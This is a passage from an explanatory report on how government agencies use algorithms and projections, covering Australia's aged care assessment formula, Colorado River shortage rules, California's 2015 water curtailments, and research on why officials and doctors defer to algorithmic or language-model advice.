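The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how many people received a wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* paraphrases Anderson as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but his investigation could not have established how many. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts one complaint from the report, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. The article rightly adds that such a case illustrates the possible harm but does not measure how common it is.

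His central recommendation is that parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. This does not depend on the formula's error rate, because even a very accurate formula will sometimes be applied to a person whose circumstances its designers did not foresee. An error rate would help estimate how often delegates would use the power and how much it would cost.

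### Parliament and the escalation route

In June 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the government began to loosen the system by letting delegates send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they found a mistake in it. HelloCare considered this change inadequate in *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). It would help someone whose assessor had ticked the wrong box, but not Nora, because her answers were accurate.

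Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, proposed a broader change in the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with only the governing Labor party opposed, as Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The House of Representatives later rejected the bill. In August the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool, but the motion does not bind the government, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*.

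Rae, the minister, opposed the bill and said it would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make people wait about five months longer. Egan called these claims unsubstantiated. On the day the bill passed the Senate, Rae promised his own "refinement" for a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not neatly capture. His positions are hard to reconcile. An override could cost billions if assessors used it to raise funding for a great many people, but they would then be disagreeing with the algorithm often. The positions could be consistent if most of the cost came from administration, or if Rae expected assessors to be too generous. He would need to publish the calculation to show which he meant.

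Under his plan, a delegate who doubts a result can refer the case to the System Governor (the secretary of the health department), who can then exercise discretion. The government announced a strengthened review route on 16 October and expects it to open for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms and plans to publish the review in the first half of 2027.

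Escalation has some advantages over letting every delegate override the formula. A small central team can treat similar cases alike, and its decisions would gradually show where the formula fails. The weakness of escalation is the number of cases it could produce. Rae said assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. If delegates referred one case in a hundred, the secretary's office would receive about 2,500 in six months, or nearly 100 a week, each concerning a frail person whom nobody there had met. The department could limit referrals by defining "exceptional" narrowly, but then escalation would correct few ordinary mistakes.

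The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the plan fell well short of independent clinical judgement and recommended that assessors have the power to override by 31 December 2026. The Ombudsman also doubted that escalation would be enough.

The Senate referred the Support at Home programme to its Community Affairs References Committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch, according to the inquiry's web page, *Support at Home Program* (2025). The committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee also had significant concerns about a new mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics thought was too inflexible at the point of assessment.

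### Has the assessor decided anything?

Sources now describe the delegate's role in three ways. The department's October 2025 briefing stated that delegates "decide on the classification levels" under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. Atkinson described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and vouching for the record. According to EconoTimes's account of the Ombudsman's report, the system makes the decision and the assessor cannot replace it.

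One way to tell whether an output advises or binds is to ask whether the official could lawfully have reached a different result on the same facts. If so, the result is the official's decision, even when it matches the model's output. Otherwise, the official decided only those parts of the matter where the law allowed a choice.

Joan's manager passes this test. Given the same 130 scores, he could lawfully have put Joan ahead of someone else, so the list is his decision, however little thought he gave it. Nora's delegate fails it, because once the answers are accurate, she must approve the level that the algorithm returns. She does decide that the record is correct, and that decision has real effects because a different answer might have produced a different level. But she does not decide that this level is right for Nora. Atkinson's description of the job is therefore close to the truth,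 but it means that no one Nora could question decided her funding level.

The test also shows why the same instruction can be lawful in one programme and unlawful in another. Officials who hold a discretion must keep an open mind about each case. If they commit in advance to following a rule regardless of the circumstances, they do what lawyers call fettering the discretion. Revenue NSW made a similar mistake when it automated a step that its statute had left to judgement. The authority's medical director would be making the same mistake if she ordered Joan's manager to accept every rank.

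The department answers that its delegates have no discretion to fetter. According to the department's summary, section 78 requires delegates to classify people using criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe, and section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes these strictly. On that view, the October instruction only told staff what the law already required. The department said it had "clear legal guidance" for this position.

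The argument is stronger for the first two layers of the algorithm than for the third. A delegate with a copy of the Rules can check what they prescribe about Nora's abilities and existing help, but she cannot calculate the effect of the compounding factors, because the Rules do not include the equations. A lawyer for someone like Nora could reasonably ask a court whether a formula outside the Rules can bind a delegate as firmly as the Rules do. An agency that wants a binding formula can avoid that question by putting the whole formula, including its weights, into the legal instrument.

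Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying that the department had not understood, and might still not understand, "key components of the legal framework it created".

If the statute named a responsible person, as Australia's drafting guidance requires when a system makes the decision, Nora would know whose decision it was in law. But if that person had no choice about the level, they could only explain the calculation. Nora wants to know why her dementia counted for so little, and the people who can answer that are those who designed the formula and those who gave it legal force.

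Legal power alone doesn't make human involvement meaningful either. Social Mag compares the Australian case with the position of France's national rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, that human control of public algorithms must be concrete and significant and that people must understand a decision well enough to contest it. Joan's manager never looks at her file, although he has the power to change the ranking. Nora's assessor may have spent three hours with her and noticed the hot tap, but has no power to change her funding level. For human involvement to be meaningful in either case, the agency would have to give the same person the information, the power to change the result, and enough time to use both.

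The reforms differ on this point. The Ombudsman, the Inspector-General and the Senate committee would give power to the people who already have the information. The government's escalation route would instead pass the information to someone who has the power. This would work only if the delegate writes the information down and the secretary's staff read it. The information could include the free-text notes, which a person can use but the algorithm cannot.

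### Settling who answers before the model goes live

An agency should check the statute, the instructions to staff and the software separately, because they may differ on whether the output is advisory or binding. In the Australian case, the software allowed staff to override the output, but the instructions forbade this for ongoing home care. Where the three conflict, the agency should follow the statute and change the instructions or the software to match.

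It should then write down who will answer each question an applicant is likely to ask. The answers depend on whether the output is advice, a default or a binding rule.

| Question | Advice | Default | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which programme is an example? | Joan's, as the statute requires | Joan's, as the software presents it | Support at Home funding levels since November 2025 |
| Who answers for wrong facts? | The official who relied on them, and whoever entered them | Whoever entered them, and the official who let the output stand | The assessor who entered them and the delegate who approved the record |
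| Who answers for the result in this case? | The official, with reasons of his or her own | The official who could have overridden it, including for doing nothing | No one at the point of assessment, beyond showing that the facts and the calculation are correct |
| Who answers for the weights? | The agency that chose the model | The agency that adopted the model and made it the default | The minister or legislature that made the rule, and the agency for any part of the formula outside it |
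| Who acts when the model does not fit the person? | The official | The official, using the override power | A senior official, if the law provides an escalation route; otherwise only those who can change the rule |
| Who answers if staff lack the time or information to judge? | The agency | The agency | The agency, for the checking of facts |

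## Basing water orders on model projections

The 2007 rules for the lower Colorado River state every threshold and every water cut, whereas Australia's home care rules bind officials to a formula but omit some of its equations. On the Colorado, officials compare the thresholds with a computer projection of a lake's level more than four months ahead. In 2015, California had a similar estimate of its water but no agreed rule for turning it into an order. When its officials tried to fine an irrigation district, they had to prove that the estimate was right, and they failed.

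Both models compare expected water supply with expected use, and neither is a machine-learning model. The order of priority among users predates both. California has priority over Arizona and Nevada on the lower Colorado, and among Californians who divert water from a river, those who began earliest generally come first. Each model determines how far up that order the cuts reach.

### From an August projection to a January cut

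Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stores water for Arizona, California and Nevada. The US Secretary of the Interior manages it under federal law through the Bureau of Reclamation, an Interior Department agency. Before 2007 no Secretary had declared a shortage on the lower Colorado River, and users could not tell how low the lake would have to fall before one did. Secretary Dirk Kempthorne set that threshold in December 2007 by signing the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007), after the seven states of the river basin sent him a joint recommendation.

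A projection becomes a cut in five steps.

1. Each month, Reclamation updates its 24-Month Study, which projects reservoir levels and releases from the previous month's contents and the latest forecasts of inflow and water use.
2. In August, staff take from the study the level they expect in Lake Mead on 1 January. Under the guidelines this figure counts, even if the lake turns out higher or lower on the day.
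3. The Secretary compares the figure with the thresholds and declares a normal year, a surplus or a shortage.
4. Reclamation records the decision in an annual operating plan, after consulting the states.
5. From January, each state receives the amount set for that tier. The guidelines leave each state to share out its water among its own users.

The amounts are in acre-feet. One acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot, or about 1.2 million litres.

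| Lake Mead on 1 January, as projected in August | Arizona | Nevada | California | Arizona's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,075 feet (normal year) | 2,800,000 | 300,000 | 4,400,000 | None |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 2,480,000 | 287,000 | 4,400,000 | 320,000 |
| 1,025 to just under 1,050 feet | 2,400,000 | 283,000 | 4,400,000 | 400,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 2,320,000 | 280,000 | 4,400,000 | 480,000 |

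Arizona receives its full share if the August study projects 1,076 feet, but loses 320,000 acre-feet if it projects 1,074 feet. The Water Education Foundation (2020) puts that loss at about 11% of the state's water from the river. California loses nothing in any tier because of its senior priority. A later drought plan added further contributions from water users, so Arizona has given up more water in recent years than the table shows.

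### Forecast error at 1,075 feet

A difference of two feet may be smaller than the model's typical error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in the August projection follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five feet. If the model projected 1,076 feet, there would be about a 42% chance of the lake standing at or below 1,075 feet on 1 January. If it projected 1,074 feet, there would be the same chance of the lake standing above 1,075 feet. Arizona would lose nothing under the first projection and 320,000 acre-feet under the second, even though each would be only slightly more likely than not to fall on the right side of the threshold. With a projection of 1,085 feet, the chance of being on the wrong side would fall to about 2%.

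To measure the projections' error, an analyst would compare each year's August projection with the actual reservoir level on the following 1 January. Any agency that bases a water cut on a projection should publish this comparison with its decision. The Bureau of Reclamation's *August 2026 Probable Minimum 24-Month Study* (2026) assumes dry conditions, and a Probable Maximum study issued the same day assumes wet ones. Together they give a range of possible levels, but they do not show how far off earlier projections were.

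The longer projections can change considerably in less than a year. In July 2025, Reclamation expected Lake Mead to stand at about 1,038 feet at the end of June 2027, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lake Mead levels could drop below historic lows by mid-2027*. By May 2026 it was projecting 1,021 feet for that summer, as The Nevada Globe's *Federal Hydrology Studies Project Lake Mead Dropping to Historic Lows* (2026) reported. Part of this 17-foot drop came from the Interior Department's decision, made between the two studies, to send less water down to Lake Mead from Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream.

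Water users can also affect the projection. Know Your Water News' *Reclamation declares Tier 1 shortage for 2026* credits conservation in Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico with keeping the lower basin out of deeper cuts that year. This influence is useful because people who see a threshold approaching have a reason to save water before August. It also means that the projection depends partly on promises about future use, so it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the weather.

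An error has an unusually large effect at the first threshold, because crossing it cuts Arizona's supply by 320,000 acre-feet, while crossing each of the next two cuts only another 80,000. The Secretary could instead have approved a sliding scale that rose evenly from no cut at 1,075 feet to 480,000 acre-feet at 1,025, so that a one-foot error would change Arizona's cut by 9,600 acre-feet. The disadvantage is that there would be reason to dispute every foot of the projection each August. Under the steps, most projections fall far enough from a threshold that nobody has much reason to dispute them.

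### What the Secretary may still decide

Once the August study projects 1,074 feet, the Secretary must follow the table unless "extraordinary circumstances arise", such as a danger to a dam or to public health. Any of the seven states can require a mid-year review, but for Lake Mead the review can only increase deliveries. The Secretary can therefore give Arizona water back if the August projection was too low, but if it was too high, he cannot impose the missed cut until the following year, which leaves less water in the lake.

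The Secretary, like the delegate who approves Nora's home care, has almost no lawful way to reach a different result, so the shortage tier is nearly a binding rule. But the Secretary can change the guidelines after consulting the states, which the delegate cannot do, so a governor can bring him complaints about either the result or the formula.

The Secretary has much more freedom over Lake Powell. The August 2025 study had put Lake Mead in the first shortage tier for 2026. Coyote Gulch's *Reclamation* (2026), a blog's copy of an official summary, reports that after an exceptionally dry winter, projections had Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet. The Interior Department used a power added to the guidelines in 2024 to cut Lake Powell's planned release for the year from 7.48 million acre-feet to 6 million.

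The difference of 1.48 million acre-feet is more than four times Arizona's first-tier cut. It did not change the states' 2026 allotments, but it left less water in Lake Mead for later years. The department's largest decision of the year does not appear in the shortage table.

### The rules after 2026

The 2007 guidelines govern operations only through 2026. Secretary Doug Burgum has since signed a ten-year framework and its first set of operating rules, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), which cover 2027 and 2028. The rules cut deliveries to the three lower states by a flat 1.25 million acre-feet in each of those years, whether the August study projects Lake Mead at 1,074 feet or 1,030.

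Arizona's share of the cut is 760,000 acre-feet, or about 27% of its normal supply. California gives up 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. This division depends on an agreement among the three states, which the Department of the Interior's announcement of 21 August, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), describes as proposed. If the states do not sign it, the Secretary divides the same total under existing law.

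A flat cut avoids the problem of projection errors near a threshold, but it also barely depends on the lake's level. Projections now determine only when the Secretary must consult others. If Lake Mead is projected to fall below 1,010 feet within 12 months, he must consult the states and tribes about further action. If the lake seems likely to reach 1,125 feet, he must consult the three lower states about restoring some water.

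At Lake Powell, by contrast, projections matter more than before, and the new rules make some allowance for error. Reclamation aims to keep the lake above 3,510 feet, ten feet higher than the 3,500-foot level it wants to protect. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power and can release water only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long use. When the August figures are poor, as they were in 2026, Reclamation announces a range of 6 to 7 million acre-feet and chooses the year's release in April, when it knows far more about the winter's snow. Waiting is a good way to handle forecast error when users can manage with a range for several months, but that may be harder for a farmer deciding in November what to plant than for a dam operator.

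### How California estimated who had run out of water

California allocates water to its farmers by the priority of their water rights, rather than by a table of lake levels. Landowners beside a river hold riparian rights, which come with the land. Other users hold appropriative rights to divert water elsewhere, ranked by date. Anyone who began diverting water this way before 19 December 1914 needed no permit. Since then, new users have needed one from the state, which now acts through the State Water Resources Control Board.

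During the drought of 2014 and 2015, the State Water Resources Control Board's Division of Water Rights estimated the natural flow of the Sacramento and San Joaquin river systems and compared it with demand in order of priority. The demand figures drew on reports from the people diverting the water, according to testimony by a staff witness for the Board.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 acre-feet is forecast to flow in June. Riparian owners and holders of rights from before 1903 report that they need 7,500. Holders of rights from 1903 to 1914 need another 3,000, for a total of 10,500, so the water runs out partway through their group. If the supply estimate is 5% too low, or if the senior users have overstated their needs by 10%, there would have been enough water for everyone in the 1903–1914 group. As at the 1,075-foot threshold on Lake Mead, a modest error affects a large amount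 of water, but here it also determines whether named irrigation districts are breaking the law.

The Board sent notices to holders of permits in the San Joaquin system on 23 April 2015 and in the Sacramento system on 1 May. On 12 June it told holders of older rights, with priority dates of 1903 or later, to stop diverting immediately and to confirm that they had.

Several districts went to court, and in July a Sacramento judge found that the Board could not order people to stop taking water without first giving them a hearing. The Board withdrew its binding orders, leaving only advice and a warning, but repeated its estimate that there was too little water for these users.

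### The case against Byron-Bethany

Five days after withdrawing the commands, the Division brought a case against the Byron-Bethany Irrigation District, which served about 160 growers and 15,000 residents and claimed a right dating from 18 May 1914. The Division's assistant deputy director issued a complaint alleging that the district had diverted water from 13 to 25 June, when none was available under its priority, and proposing a penalty of $1,553,250. In a separate action, the Division sought to stop the neighbouring West Side Irrigation District, whose right dated from 1916, from diverting water.

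Both districts asked for a hearing, and the Board separated the people bringing the case from those judging it. The prosecution staff could not discuss the case privately with Board members, who could consider only the evidence in the record (State Water Resources Control Board, 2016). This comes close to what Bovens means by accountability, although the prosecution staff and the Board members worked for the same agency.

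The hearing opened on 21 March 2016 with the question of whether water had been available. According to the draft order in the State Water Resources Control Board's *Consideration of a Proposed Order Dismissing the Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2016), the prosecution presented its method, and several parties then moved to dismiss the case without presenting any evidence of their own. The hearing officers let the prosecution question its witnesses again and let the other parties cross-examine them. The draft order still found that the prosecution had not met its burden of proof. The Los Angeles Times' *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district* (2016) reported that the order cited "inconsistencies in the water availability analysis".

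The full Board dismissed both cases on 7 June. It planned a workshop on improving its calculations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State water board drops record $1.5-million drought fine* (2016).

The prosecution had relied on an analysis that the Division prepared as a forecasting tool, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Hearings Program* page. That probably explains much of the failure. A forecast that is roughly right across two river systems can be good enough to warn thousands of users, but to fine Byron-Bethany, officials had to show that there was no water for a right of that date, at that place, on 13 particular days. By March 2016 they no longer needed a forecast for those days. They could have recalculated the available water from recorded flows and diversions, tested how much the result changed when they varied the uncertain figures, and presented that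 analysis at the hearing.

The case was dismissed because the officials had not proved that Byron-Bethany lacked a right to the water, but the dismissal did not establish that it had one. The order also affirmed the Board's authority over rights as old as the district's, and the districts sued over both the order and the notices, according to *The State Water Board's 2015 curtailment notices and proceedings* (Maven's Notebook, 2017).

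### The 2022 ruling

Six years later, the California Court of Appeal ruled on the question of authority without examining the model. In the *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022), it held that the accuracy of the Board's claim about insufficient water was "not material". The Board had relied on section 1052(a) of the state Water Code, which treats unauthorised diversion as trespass. The court held that this section did not let the Board curtail a whole class of valid pre-1914 rights merely because it believed there was too little water. The Board had argued that the section would be useless in a severe drought without this power, but the court answered that the policy was for the legislature to decide.

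After the ruling, the Board could still investigate a particular district and stop it from taking more than its right allowed. It could also make emergency regulations under section 1058.5, which last one year and can be renewed while the emergency continues. The judges thought the 2015 curtailments might well have been lawful if the Board had used such regulations.

By then the Board had adopted a regulation for the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. As the court describes it, once the Board determines that flows cannot support all diversions, its designated official may issue curtailment orders by priority. The word "may" leaves the decision to that official, so the estimate is only advice. The regulation supplies the legal power missing in 2015 but does not make an estimate accurate, so an agency that copied only this part of the reform could lose its next hearing for the same reason it lost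 the last one.

### How a right-holder contests an order

A Californian right-holder can fight at several points, and the cost of losing differs at each.

- **Before complying:** The holder can ask a court to block the order, as the districts did in July 2015. They won within weeks on the lack of a hearing, without having to disprove the estimate.
- **After an enforcement complaint:** The holder can demand a hearing, cross-examine the staff who ran the model and argue that they have not met their burden of proof. Byron-Bethany did this successfully, but it had kept pumping and risked a fine of more than $1.5 million.
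- **After the Board's decision:** An interested person has 30 days to petition for reconsideration, according to the covering letter to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Order WR 2016-0015* (2016).
- **Against the regulation itself:** The holder can challenge both the emergency regulation and the orders made under it. A ranch irrigation company tried this over limits on Deer Creek, which the Board had imposed to protect threatened fish, and lost in 2020.

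A district that obeyed the June notice and let its crops dry out never faced a complaint, so it had no enforcement hearing where it could challenge the estimate. The trial court held that the Board should have given users a chance to challenge the basis for the notices, and the Board did not appeal that finding. The litigation over the 2015 notices lasted seven years, too long to help growers who needed water that summer.

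### Agreeing the rule or proving the result

The Colorado approach suits a river with a few large claimants who can negotiate for years before the water runs short. Arizona knew from 2007 how much water it would lose if the projection was 1,074 feet, and each August it had more than four months to prepare. Nobody had to prove during a drought that the lake was low enough to justify a cut. The states had also accepted the steps and the source of the projection, which makes a large cut easier to defend than one announced in June.

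But an agreed rule can become outdated. The deepest cut in the 2007 table took 500,000 acre-feet from the three states together, and the cut for 2027 is two and a half times as large. The states and the department had to keep adding to the original agreement as the drought became worse than it had provided for. Such a rule also gives individual users little say. The guidelines let a water contractor appeal Reclamation's accounting of conserved water, first within the department and then in court. For general disputes over operations, they provide for talks between the Secretary and the governors, so an Arizona grower who doubts the August projection has to persuade the governor to raise the issue.

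California's approach is fairer to the individual user. Thousands of people hold rights of different ages and sizes, many of them poorly documented, and officials could not settle them all in a single table. Requiring officials to prove their result exposed a weak analysis that the Board might otherwise have kept using. But it also causes delay, and a junior user who keeps pumping during the legal dispute may be taking senior users' water.

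Most agencies would do better to settle the rule and the method before the dry year and let users challenge the facts during it. In the winter, users could argue about how the agency will estimate flow and what margin of error it will allow before cutting anyone off. In July, a district would have a few days to show that the agency had the wrong priority date or had counted a neighbour's demand twice. To fine someone later, the agency would still have to prove its case from measured flows.

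## Why officials follow the top-ranked option and how to detect it

Officials such as Joan's manager may have good reasons to approve a ranking unchanged, even though they are free to change it. An agency that wants to change their behaviour has to know those reasons.

### Reasons for approving the list

The simplest reason officials follow the top-ranked option is that the list is usually right. If Joan's manager has checked 200 ranks over the years and found four mistakes, it would be unreasonable for him to be very suspicious of the next one.

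Checking also takes time. At 45 minutes a file, reading just the ten files closest to the cut-off would take him a full working day.

Officials also follow rankings because their attention lapses. Automation bias can lead an official to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alert (an error of omission), as described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The manager's screen makes errors of omission more likely, since it shows him 40 names and Joan is 52nd.

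The remaining reason is that the manager risks more blame by changing the list than by approving it. If he moves Joan up and she does badly, his superiors will ask why he interfered, whereas if he approves the list and a patient does badly, he can say he followed the procedure.

### What a departure costs the official

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model of this last reason. A designer chooses an algorithm that recommends one of two actions, and a person with some private information then decides. Both want to avoid the same mistakes, but the person suffers an extra loss from a mistake made against the recommendation. The main example is a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, after which the defendant commits a crime.

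As a simplified illustration, suppose both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and the manager thinks there is a chance *p* that Joan should have the last place instead of the person ranked fortieth. His loss from a mistake is L if he followed the list and L + D if he departed from it. His expected loss is therefore *p*L if he follows the list and (1 − *p*)(L + D) if he departs from it. He departs only when following has the larger expected loss, which happens when *p* exceeds (L + D)/(2L + D).

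| Extra cost of a mistaken departure | Calculation | How likely Joan's claim must be before he departs |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | L ÷ 2L | More than 0.50 |
| D = L | 2L ÷ 3L | More than 0.67 |
| D = 3L | 4L ÷ 5L | More than 0.80 |

If an official is 75% sure that Joan should have the place, he moves her up when D equals L. When D is 3L, he keeps the list's order, even though he is still 75% sure that the list is wrong about her.

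The formula separates what the manager believes from what he fears. His estimate of *p* should already take account of Joan's rank, so he will follow the ranking more often if it is reliable, which lowers *p*, or if D is large, which raises the threshold. An outsider who sees only his decisions cannot tell which of these explains them.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger D never makes people follow recommendations less and never improves the results for the public, because officials stop acting on what they know. In some settings, giving a recommendation does more harm than giving none. If people are afraid to overrule a particular recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers have the algorithm give it less often, or withhold it when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Joan's authority could withhold its ranking near the cut-off by listing everyone within five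 points of it in alphabetical order and asking the manager to choose among them. That discards some information, so it makes sense only if the manager knows things about the patients that the points table leaves out.

Paperwork adds a burden that the formula omits, since the manager has to fill in the form whether or not the departure proves right. If that burden is equivalent to 0.2L, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60 even when D is zero. An agency sets much of this burden itself through its rules for departures.

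### Cover for judges in Kentucky

A recommendation can also lessen the consequences officials face for mistakes they make by following it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Court staff scored each defendant with a checklist of up to 24 points, which the state had derived from a regression on its own records. They could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving staff a reason as short as "flight risk".

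Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level when doing so had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and then attributed a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone for cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

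The judges already had most of the risk information, so new knowledge cannot explain much of this. According to Albright, the recommendation gave them cover because the legislature would share the blame for a bad release. In the simplified formula, halving the penalty for wrongly following a recommendation raises the threshold for departing from it to 0.67, as does doubling the penalty for wrongly departing.

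The size of the effect is much better established than its cause. Only anecdotes support the idea that judges follow advice to protect themselves from blame, such as New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may simply have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. Whatever their reason, they changed their decisions a great deal in response to advice they could reject in a few words.

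### Contrary evidence in the next column

So far, this section has described officials who have their own view but hesitate to act on it. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following a model's advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes.

Researchers asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Participants saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score out of ten, with a stated accuracy of 95%. The scores always conflicted with the evaluations, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had.

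In the first study, 11.5% of 605 citizens dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. In the second study, of 904 citizens, the rates were 10.8% and 9.5%. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, at 4.8% compared with 8.6%.

These results count against the idea that officials will trust a number just because a computer produced it. They are weaker evidence about Joan's manager, because the contrary evidence in the experiment was hard to miss, in the next column of a three-row table, and participants didn't risk their careers by rejecting the score. The task also had no correct answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, the people who ignored it may have made the worse choice.

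The findings on selective adherence conflict. In the second study, participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p=0.04), which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing her in 5.0% of cases with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% with the Dutch one. Their survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that counted nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The respondents may also have guessed what the survey was about.

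Court records give some support to the worry that officials follow algorithmic advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges accepted low risk scores more readily for white defendants than for Black ones.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Real officials sometimes catch errors that nobody has pointed out to them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, which two predictive models calculated from records of past cases. If the predicted risk that a child would enter care was high enough, investigation was "mandatory", though a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

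The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been feeding zeros into the models, so some workers had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. These departures from the tool look like good ones, because when investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those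 whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

The 57% figure does not mean that the workers were fooled more than half the time, because a family just below the mandatory threshold may well need a visit, and the workers investigated about 45% of all the referrals studied. Most of the scoring errors were also small, so many were hard for the workers to notice.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to other information. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's system, where the data was correct. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. Staff hired after a score is introduced may never learn to work without it, and the study could not test them. Joan's manager has much less information than these workers had.

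### Doctors with current AI advice

The score in Allegheny County was just a number. Language models present their advice with reasoning and often references, and recent trials suggest that experts find such advice harder to resist. The trials involve doctors answering test questions rather than officials ranking applicants, so the percentages may differ for officials.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether the cited sources supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 mistakes and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

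In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the system's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more leniently. Still, an agency that adds references or reasons to a ranking should not assume that its officials will then catch more errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, mentions an earlier experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not fix the problem.

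Training may not prevent this deference either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in one arm of the trial but not the other. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

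Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both trials. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but people who rarely see mistakes get less practice spotting them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against a bad algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require an official to keep discretion over the decision or to have "meaningful" involvement in it.

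Green argues that most research shows people are poor at checking a model's advice. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust a model more even when it is wrong. Policies that require officials to do this checking also lead legislatures to allow faulty models that they would otherwise have refused to let decide cases. When a model harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little say in how the system worked.

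One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court that judges could consider a commercial risk score in sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useless if judges would have passed the same sentence without it, and that it can only improve sentences by changing them. This argument is a little too quick, since a score can properly tip a close case without deciding every case. But it does show how little the court asked about what judges would do with the score.

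Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green thinks an agency should repair or abandon a model that would be safe only if officials constantly overrode it.

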